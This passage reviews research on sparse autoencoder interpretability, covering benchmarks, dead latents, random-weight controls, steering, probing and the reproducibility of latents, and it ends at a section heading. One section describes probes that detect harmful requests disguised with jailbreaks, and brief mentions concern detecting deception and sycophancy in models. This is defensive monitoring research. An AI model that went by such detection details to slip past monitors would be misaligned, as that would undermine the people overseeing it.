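In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) compared five types of SAE on data with 16,384 known features and a true L0 of 34. The type with the most accurate reconstruction was poor at finding the features. The latents of the type that found them best reached an F1 score of about 0.88, despite its poor reconstruction. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, with a maximum of 1.) Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.97, so the information was available in the data.

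Raising L0 in this benchmark mostly replaced one kind of error with another, as latents missed fewer cases of their feature but gave more false alarms. No value of L0 made any of the five SAE types nearly perfect, even though the data met the basic assumption behind SAEs, that activity is a sum of a few feature directions.

### Dead latents in a hybrid autoencoder

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) used a much lower L0 in an image model. They attached SAEs to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. During training, they cut the number of active latents per image from 500 to 50, out of 8,192.

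A latent counted as dead if it was active on fewer than one image in a thousand. The share of dead latents rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on simple black-and-white shapes, and from 4.8% to 62.7% on coloured three-dimensional scenes. The reconstruction error stayed stable, so it did not reveal the problem. Using an L1 penalty instead of a fixed limit left even more latents dead, 41.7% on the shapes and 90.6% on the scenes. Another 100 rounds of training revived no latents on the shapes and reduced the dead share on the scenes by only about three percentage points.

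Roy and colleagues call this a collapse of interpretability and argue that it is intrinsic to sparsification. The evidence for that is weak. A dead latent wastes space in the dictionary, but it doesn't make the other latents harder to understand. These computer-generated images vary in only five or six ways, such as shape, size and colour, and may not need thousands of latents. The share of dead latents also depends heavily on the training method. In 2024, Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead latents without precautions, but only 7% in their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, after they changed the starting weights and added a loss term that reactivated dead latents.

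A better sign of lost interpretability would be a fall in the number of specialised latents, which each carry a lot of information about one property of the image. On the coloured scenes, this number fell from 905 to 328. For the simple shapes, one table in the paper gives 1,188 specialised latents at the end, but another gives 1,188 at the start and 328 at the end. The extra training begins from about 1,188, which suggests that the first table is right and that the number for the simple shapes may not have fallen to 328.

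### A benchmark with sparsity in its formula

Some researchers include sparsity in the interpretability score itself. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, wanted a cheap way to score SAEs without asking a language model to judge them. They generated 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair about the same subject, and recorded which latents were active on each story. The contrast score C is the largest difference in any one latent between the two stories. The independence score I is the largest departure of any latent from its average over all the pairs. The final score is

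C + I − 0.25 S

where S is the SAE's "sparsity". The passage that introduces this penalty gives no formula for S. S was lowest for the largest dictionaries, which would make sense if it is the share of latents that are active. In that case the formula takes points away from SAEs that are less sparse.

The researchers chose the weight 0.25 because it gave the best match with SAEBench, an established set of SAE tests that does use a language model to score interpretability. They compared how the two benchmarks ranked every pair among 48 SAEs. The rankings agreed on 70.12% of the pairs without the penalty, 75.53% with a weight of 1, and 77.30% with a weight of 0.25.

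This is some evidence that S helps to predict the SAEBench score. The gain from the best weight is 81 of 1,128 pairs, and it may be slightly too large, because Gulko and colleagues chose the weight using the same SAEs on which they reported the agreement. They had another 45 SAEs, but no SAEBench scores to compare them with.

The SAEBench and CE-Bench scores are weak evidence that sparsity makes an SAE easier to understand. SAEBench's automated interpretability score is a proxy, and a sparser SAE may do well on it because its latents are easier to describe, even if they miss cases or mix features. Sparser SAEs gain points on CE-Bench by definition, so its score can't provide independent support. To get that support, researchers would have to leave the sparsity term, S, out of the score and check the revised score against people's understanding or known features.

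### Does a real model have a true L0?

The best argument that there is a right number comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activity on any text is exactly a sum of at most K feature directions from a fixed list, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other suitable dictionary can describe the activity exactly with a maximum below K per text. A dictionary with fewer directions in total would need at least 2K of them on some texts. The theorem excludes dictionaries whose directions are almost identical, so the infinite dictionary with one active latent is not a counterexample.

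For example, someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might save a word by inventing a single one for the pair. But to describe a tree in a field, they would need that word and another for "no pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would then work better. The combined word helps only if the two things always occur together. Absorption depends on a similar regularity, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

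The theorem doesn't show that real models meet its assumptions, so Peng and colleagues tested predictions that follow from them. If the features are real, many of those in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, though the rest lacked a match in at least one. Some broad features that disappeared as the SAEs grew also came back at still larger sizes, as the theory predicts. These results are evidence against the view that latents simply become narrower as SAEs grow. They support the existence of stable features more directly than they support one value of L0.

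Even if the features exist, the theorem's K is the largest number needed for any text, whereas L0 is an average. A token in a legal contract may need more features than a comma. The right average also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because the SAE could represent only the more common features. They also suspected, from the pattern of activity in Gemma-2-2b at an L0 of 750, that some latents were active too often and others too seldom, in which case no single average would suit both.

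The best L0 also depends on the test. In *A is for Absorption*, latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2b, well below the 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* found best for layer 5. The two papers used different SAEs and tasks, and Chanin and colleagues warned against inferring an optimal L0 from their results because the results varied by letter. The same warning applies to the peak at 200, which is an average over tasks that researchers chose.

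More fundamentally, a layer's activity may not be a sum of a few separate directions. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Two latents can describe any point on the circle if their values may be negative, but an SAE can also use many latents, each covering a small arc, with only one active at a time. The L0 for a day would be 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that an SAE must split a feature among many latents if the feature needs more dimensions than the SAE may have active latents and the error must stay low. Part of a layer's activity may also be dense, with no short description. The artificial data can't show whether real models have a true L0, because the researchers built one into the data.

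A mixed latent can be correct. If the model itself uses one direction for two things that usually occur together, an SAE with separate latents for them would match the world better but the model worse. Shi and colleagues point out that calling a mixed latent an error requires saying what the SAE was supposed to recover. Researchers can't tell from L0 or reconstruction error whether the model represents the two things together or separately. They would need evidence about the model itself, for instance from changing one feature in its activity and checking whether the behaviour linked to that feature changes without the behaviour linked to the other.

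## Do good scores show that real features were found?

Good scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found features the model learned. Automated interpretability scores can be about as high for a model with random weights as for a trained one, and SAEs with partly random latents score nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on several standard tests. Higher scores only weakly predict whether latents are useful for steering a model. Simple methods usually detect known concepts better than latents do.

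### Models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For another, they kept the trained model's word vectors and randomized the rest. A third was Pythia before training.

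They then gave 100 latents from each SAE an automated interpretability score, using a variant in which the language model judges whether marked words in a text activated the latent. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect description scores 1.

In many settings the trained and random models had similar scores. This could mean that the language model gives high scores to almost anything. To test this, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, so that "bank" produced a different input each time it appeared. The scores fell almost to 0.5. The method can therefore distinguish activity that depends on the text from activity that doesn't, but it often can't distinguish a trained model from a random one.

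The gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, and an earlier study of one-layer models had also found a clear difference. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control, perhaps because larger models came with larger SAEs, whose latents may be more specific and so easier to describe.

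Heap and colleagues did find one simple measure that separated trained from random models, the entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens. A latent that is active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

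Entropy measures abstractness only indirectly, though. It was highest in the noise control, where latents responded to unrelated words, so a high value is a good sign only if the latent also has an accurate description. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) proposes a different measure of abstractness and notes that the usual ways of validating latents do not generally separate abstract latents from those tied to single tokens.

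### Structure that comes from the text

One reply is that the SAEs made no mistake. Language has structure before any model processes it, and a random network may preserve that structure. In the toy layer for French, law and cooking, a text's activity is the sum of the directions for the features it has. Suppose that a random layer multiplies this activity by a fixed table of weights W:

W(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃) = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + z₃(Wd₃)

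Each direction d has moved, but the amounts z are the same, so the activity is still a sum of one direction for French, one for law and one for cooking. An SAE could find the new directions, and "legal language" would accurately describe one of them.

Real networks also contain steps other than simple multiplication. Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with such steps and found that its output looked sparse even when its input was noise with no features in it. Random networks may therefore create some apparent structure as well as preserve structure from their input. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

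Chess provides some support for the reply, since an earlier study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from text because a useful chess concept, such as a fork, is not necessarily rare and has no word of its own in the list of moves, whereas in text most concepts are rare and words already line up with them.

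*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the raw dimensions of a model's activity, without an SAE. Its random-weight control worked on language, with three trained models scoring 0.76 to 0.84 and versions with random weights scoring 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the random versions' scores above 0.5 to similarities between word vectors that survive the random weights.

If the reply is right, a latent in a random network can be readable and correctly described, but its high score then reflects the text rather than anything the model learned. Someone who wants to know whether a model has learned to deceive needs a result that a random network would not also produce. Retraining the SAEs may help. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores for SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, but the latents did not recur when the researchers retrained the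 SAEs from different starting points.

### Latents with random parts

Another way to test the scores is to leave the model alone and make part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which sets how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: every latent has a random direction that never changes, but the encoder can learn when to activate it.
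- Soft-frozen decoder: directions start at random and can change, but the cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns that activate each latent are random, and the SAE can learn only the thresholds and the decoder.

On the main measures, the best handicapped SAE scored close to a fully trained one. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

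These figures are for whichever handicapped version did best on each test, and no single version did equally well on all of them. The table gives averages over three training runs on activity from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
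| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and several layers, the trained SAE did significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is a little too strong. But the differences were often small. On the probing test, where guessing gives 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved most of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues think size explains much of this, because among more than 70,000 latents a few will match almost any concept by luck.

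The interpretability result is less damaging than it looks, because an interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, and the encoder in the soft-frozen version could still learn this timing. That version scored about as well as the trained SAE. When the researchers froze the encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore fell when the activation patterns were random, although some random patterns still looked meaningful.

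Soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests. For example, adding 0.8 times a random starting direction to 0.6 times a real feature perpendicular to it gives a direction with a cosine of 0.8 with the start, which the rule allows, and 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn a lot about real features. Korznikov and colleagues also tried requiring a cosine of at least 0.95 with the start, which limits the cosine with a perpendicular feature to at most about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

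The causal editing test can also give a failed SAE nearly the same score as a trained one. Researchers change the latents for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score gives equal weight to whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing would score 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of 0 and performed at chance in probing, but it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

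### Known features, mostly missed

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set its L0 to 20, so a wrong L0 can't explain the results. Some features were active on about 6% of inputs and others on about 3 in a million, since features in real models seem to range from common to very rare.

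Four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. This is a problem for safety work because the feature that matters may be rare, like the direction in the earlier example that responds only to requests for help with a crime.

TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, was the exception, recovering 43% of the features. In an easier test where all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while a related design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter rule allows fewer wrong solutions.

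Frozen versions of TopK did nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma-2-2B, but this doesn't justify their claim that TopK's success is an artifact of the simplified data. By their own argument, the standard tests can't show whether an SAE has found real features, so similar scores on those tests can't show that TopK failed to find them. TopK also came first when they tried the four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated.

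TopK's success depends on its settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe another artificial test in which TopK recovered 98.4% of features with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. The ranking of designs can also change. The Matryoshka design came last in Korznikov and colleagues' test on SynthSAEBench, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built that benchmark, found that a version of Matryoshka matched the known features best. The two teams used different settings and different measures of success.

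### From readable latents to steering

Even if the scores don't prove that latents are real features, they might still help people choose a better tool for tasks such as steering. In steering, researchers add a latent's direction to the model's activations while it generates text, to push the text towards a concept such as cake.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They took interpretability scores from SAEBench, a benchmark that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines, and steering scores from another benchmark, AxBench. For steering, a language model rates whether the text includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if the text fails completely on any of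 the three.

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It was 0.18 at an L0 of 160 and −0.22 at 520. Each group had only 15 SAEs, and only the result for the sparsest group was statistically clear.

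Most latents steered badly, with average steering scores between 0.13 and 0.17 in the three models. When Wang and colleagues kept only latents that strongly changed the model's confidence about its next word, the averages rose to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among these latents, but they compared interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain from the selection, not with its steering score afterwards. An SAE that steers well from the start may gain less and still have a higher score after selection. The correlation of −0.07 therefore shows only that interpretability scores don't predict which SAEs gain most from selection.

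In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report better results with latents. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the best matches that also seemed likely to affect the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On AxBench, these latents came close to the reference score for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but asking the model to mention the concept still worked better. SAEs with a high L0 could also be used for steering, which casts doubt on the importance of sparsity in Wang and colleagues' results. However, they chose concepts for which they had already found a good latent, so their method may not work for a concept that somebody else chooses.

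Better descriptions of latents can also help. The usual description covers only the texts that activate a latent. *From Input to Output* (2026) adds how changing the latent affects the model's output. Using these descriptions to choose latents improved steering by 23% over using all the latents.

What activates a latent can be quite different from what the latent does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the coefficients that link latents to a model's answers with the measured effects of steering those latents. For the latents with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect, and in 21% to 50% of cases it had the opposite sign. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) found that few latents have the same simple effect in every context. Latents for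 fixed information, such as a fact about a person, had more orderly effects than latents for operations that depend on the context. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning and influence the model without being a reliable way to control it.

Successful steering is also weak evidence that a model uses a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing along a direction with two parts. The first part varied with the concept but did not affect the output, while the second could affect the output but was normally inactive. Moving along the direction activated the second part and changed the answer through a route the model had not been using.

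### Detecting harmful requests

Detection is a fairer test of whether latents match concepts, because it requires only reading the model's activity, not controlling its output. SAE latents are usually compared with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the numbers in a layer's activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods at detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained on prompts disguised with some jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) and tested on prompts disguised with others.

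The linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the new jailbreaks. Single latents could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further SAE training on chat data closed about half the gap. The researchers had expected the latents to do better, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of numbers.

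Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activity. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it kept using SAEs as a tool.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods more broadly, on 113 datasets. They included conditions in which they expected latents to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. Under normal conditions, the probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets.

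How often SAE probes won depended heavily on which probes they were compared with. SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that saw only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a more favourable study of SAE classifiers compared them only with last-token probes.

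A latent can have a good description and still fail. One described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for English text but didn't indicate that the latent would miss the French phrase.

Neither greater sparsity nor newer designs improved detection much. Among SAEs of the same size, those with a higher L0 made better probes. Across eight designs released between 2023 and 2024, newer ones had better reconstruction, but detection improved only slightly and the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team, concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for practical usefulness.

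Latents did help people inspect their data. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the comparison, and removing them probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws in their data, but could also find them by checking which ordinary texts most strongly activated a linear probe. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compared two probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The one built on latents was less accurate than the one built on raw activity, but it relied on a few strong latents that a person could examine.

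The DeepMind team also criticised the usual way of averaging interpretability scores. Suppose 9,000 latents each respond to one particular pair of words and score 1, while another 1,000 are active on every token and score 0. The average is 0.9, even though on any token at most one of the latents that score 1 is active, alongside all 1,000 that score 0. The team recommends also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent is active, which here would be about 0.001.

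### Would perfect latents do better?

In a comment on the DeepMind post, the researcher Sam Marks argued that these comparisons don't test whether SAEs found the right features. Even an SAE that split a model's activity perfectly into understandable parts might not beat a linear probe on new data. He thought the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they may not, however good the SAE is. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those they recognise as irrelevant.

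Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three datasets, using a language model to rank the latents by relevance. Using only the most relevant latent instead of eight slightly improved performance on new data for two datasets and worsened it for the third.

The DeepMind researchers partly agree with Marks. They acknowledge that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. They still count the size of the gap against SAEs, because people need to detect harmful intent and a linear probe can do it.

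Artificial data can separate these explanations. Linear probes also beat the best SAE on SynthSAEBench, where every target is a real feature by construction. Vague concepts therefore can't explain the gap there, and at least part of it comes from the SAEs. The test did not include new kinds of data, so it doesn't settle Marks's point about them.

A model's own concept may also differ from the one in the labels. Another commenter imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always matches people's idea of harmful intent. A latent for this concept would score worse on human labels than a linear probe, even though it described the model correctly. The commenter suggested instead testing how well latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a prompt after seeing only part of it.

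## Do the numbers stay the same when they are measured again?

The average score of a whole SAE usually comes out nearly the same a second time. Results for single latents often don't, and the ranking of similar SAEs can depend on luck. A number can change for four reasons:

- the evaluation seed, which sets the random choices in a test, such as which latents it samples;
- the training seed, which sets the random values from which an SAE starts;
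- the threshold, a cut-off above which a feature counts as found;
- the pipeline, meaning choices such as the text collection and the language model that describes the latents.

Repeating a test with a new evaluation seed checks only the first of these.

### Scoring one autoencoder five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin checked whether SAEBench scores repeat when the same SAE is scored again, whether they improve with training and separate different SAEs, and whether they track how well SAEs recover known features in artificial data.

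For the first check, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2b, so any variation came from the evaluation. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that can be established with 95% confidence by evaluating each SAE once.

| Score | Mean | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
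|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses probes that each detect one profession in short biographies. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more this harms that probe than the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) uses a probe trained on texts in which, for example, profession and gender always go together. It removes the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

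The percentage for TPP is high partly because the score is close to zero. But the last column shows the same problem, since a single run of each can't reliably separate two SAEs unless their scores differ by almost as much as the average score. The smallest reliable difference is 3.93 standard deviations, which is √2 (because both scores vary) times 2.78 (because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation). By the same reasoning, averaging five runs of each SAE would lower the smallest reliable difference for TPP from 0.083 to about 0.03.

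A score can be repeatable and still not reflect serious damage to an SAE. Chanin shuffled the directions in an SAE's decoder, so that latents had one another's directions. The probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, because they depend only on when latents are active. TPP and SCR are noisier, but they fell to about zero.

### Training for longer and training again

Chanin then trained four SAEs of two designs and scored them repeatedly during training. Scores for reconstruction, probing and automated interpretability improved, but SCR and TPP often got worse. When the tests removed 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs as training went on. When the tests removed 10, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for two.

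A harder check used four SAEs of the same design that differed in one setting. Chanin trained each from three seeds and measured how much of the variation in each score came from the setting, the seed and the stage of training. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly separated the four settings: four basic reconstruction metrics, two versions of the 113-dataset probing test and one score for editing facts. The settings may still differ on the other 27 metrics, because three seeds may be too few to reveal a small difference.

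On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds had a different best setting. If the best of the four settings were random for each seed, all three would differ 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 metrics. The nine cases illustrate how easily one training run can mislead, but they are not additional evidence that the metrics are poor.

### Checking the scores against known features

The third check used SynthSAEBench's artificial data to rank 35 trained SAEs by how closely their latents' directions matched the known features. A good metric should rank the SAEs similarly, with a rank correlation near 1.

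Sparse probing scores with 16 latents had correlations with SAE quality between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on whether the target was a single feature or a combination. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting of 10 latents. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at the same setting but −0.64 with 500 latents, so better SAEs tended to score lower there. Even with 10 latents, an SAE built from the correct features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either TPP or SCR.

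A high sparse probing score can't distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one in this test. Nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features, although the average cosine similarity between latents and known features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The audit could not check automated interpretability in the same way because the artificial data contain no text.

### Two autoencoders from the same data

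The scores above describe whole SAEs, so they don't show whether individual latents reappear after retraining. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using SAEs trained on the same data in the same order that differed only in the random seed.

Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

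By this rule, two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose also compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are easy to describe. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, although the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. Latents found in more of the SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not prove that a latent will recur.

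The overlap also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. It fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty had found an overlap above 90% in GPT-2.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a less discouraging account of the latents that disappear. Its researchers trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. (The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the model, the dictionary size and the matching rule were different.)

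The latents that rarely recurred contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Because they were active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable latents, and this still did much less damage. Many of them responded to word fragments or punctuation. A small average effect doesn't make these latents, or rare directions in general, safe to ignore.

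Separate runs may also describe the same part of the model's activity with different latents. Suppose that one SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has these:

- (2, 2, −1)/3
- (2, −1, 2)/3
- (−1, 2, 2)/3

The highest cosine between a latent in one SAE and a latent in the other is 2/3, so no latent meets the 0.7 rule and the overlap is zero. But both sets of latents span the same three-dimensional space and have an effective rank of 3.

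Consistent with this, the unstable latents in GPT-2 spanned very similar spaces from one run to another. Across all 96 seeds, the effective rank of the unstable latents' directions stayed between 0.59 and 0.65 times the number of neurons, and that of the stable ones between 0.80 and 0.81 times. An effective dimension can therefore be repeatable even when the latents it is computed from are not.

Benchmark scores can also stay steady while the latents change. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstruction and probing scores close to the reference's, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched those in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Given the overlaps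 that Paulo and Belrose found, even two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens may share well under half of their latents, so the 29% figure is less alarming than it seems.

Agreement between runs means little if the runs started from the same random values. *Aligned Training* (2026) argues that archetypal SAEs appear stable because their runs share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose have the same concern about an earlier study that matched latents across layers, because it used a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had started from a single seed.

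### How a tiny change can add a whole dimension

Feature dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, can change abruptly even within a single training run. Suppose a layer with two neurons has learned only the feature French, with the direction (1, 0). The feature law has the direction (0, 0) and scores 0 by convention. A small training step then moves law to (0, 0.001). No other feature extends along that direction, so the numerator and denominator of the formula are both 0.000001, and law scores 1. The layer's total rises from 1 to 2, although the layer has hardly changed.

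Tajfar and Tajfar prove that such a jump is always exactly 1 and occurs only if some direction is perpendicular to all the other features. If cooking already had the direction (0, 1), law would have to share it, and the same small step would give law a score of about 0.000001.

Their remedy is to add a constant λ to the denominator:

D̃ᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / (Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ)

With λ = 0.01 and no cooking direction, a law direction scores 0.0001 at length 0.001, 0.5 at length 0.1, and 0.99 at length 1. The score now rises gradually as the model learns the feature. However, adding λ lowers every score slightly, and somebody has to choose its value.

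Another way to avoid the jump is to ignore features with very short directions, but this can do more harm. Tajfar and Tajfar trained 12 toy models to fit 400 features into 30 neurons. The scores in each model should add up to about 30, and without a cut-off the totals were within 0.3% of that. Ignoring directions of length 0.2 or less left one model's total 24.8% short. Someone who saw only that total might have concluded that the rule had failed. The smoothed total stayed above 90% of the expected value for every λ the researchers tried within a range fixed in advance, though a much larger λ cut it to about half.

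### How most features can change while the average stays still

Tajfar and Tajfar also examined the share of known features that an SAE recovers. They made artificial data from 384 features in 100 dimensions and trained three SAEs on it, each with 1,024 latents and a different seed. A feature's score is its cosine with the closest latent, ignoring the sign, and the feature counts as recovered if the score reaches a threshold. The standard threshold for these data is 0.927, an angle of about 22 degrees.

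| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered, threshold 0.8 | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Recovered, threshold 0.9 | 64% | 69% | 64% |
| Recovered, threshold 0.927 | 25% | 33% | 22% |
| Average score, no threshold | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.901 |

The same SAE can recover nearly all of the features or about a quarter of them, depending on the threshold. At the standard threshold, 55% of the features were recovered with only one or two of the three seeds. The average score differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds.

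Both results can be true because many features score close to the threshold. Suppose two features score 0.92 and 0.94 in one run and swap scores in the next. With a threshold of 0.927, both change status, but the average stays at 0.93 and the share recovered stays at one half. Similarly, 91 features rose above the threshold and 60 fell below it between seeds 0 and 1, so 151 changed status while the total recovered rose by only 31.

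The average is better for comparing two whole SAEs, but it doesn't show whether an SAE has recovered one particular feature, such as deception. The instability at the threshold is informative for that purpose, although the feature's cosine in each run would be more useful than a yes-or-no result.

These were small SAEs on simple data, with only three seeds, so the 55% is not an estimate for language models. But a threshold exaggerates small changes regardless of the SAE's size, the data or the number of seeds. The 0.7 rule for shared latents could in principle do the same, though Paulo and Belrose found that most latents scored well above or well below 0.7.

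### Different texts and a different judge

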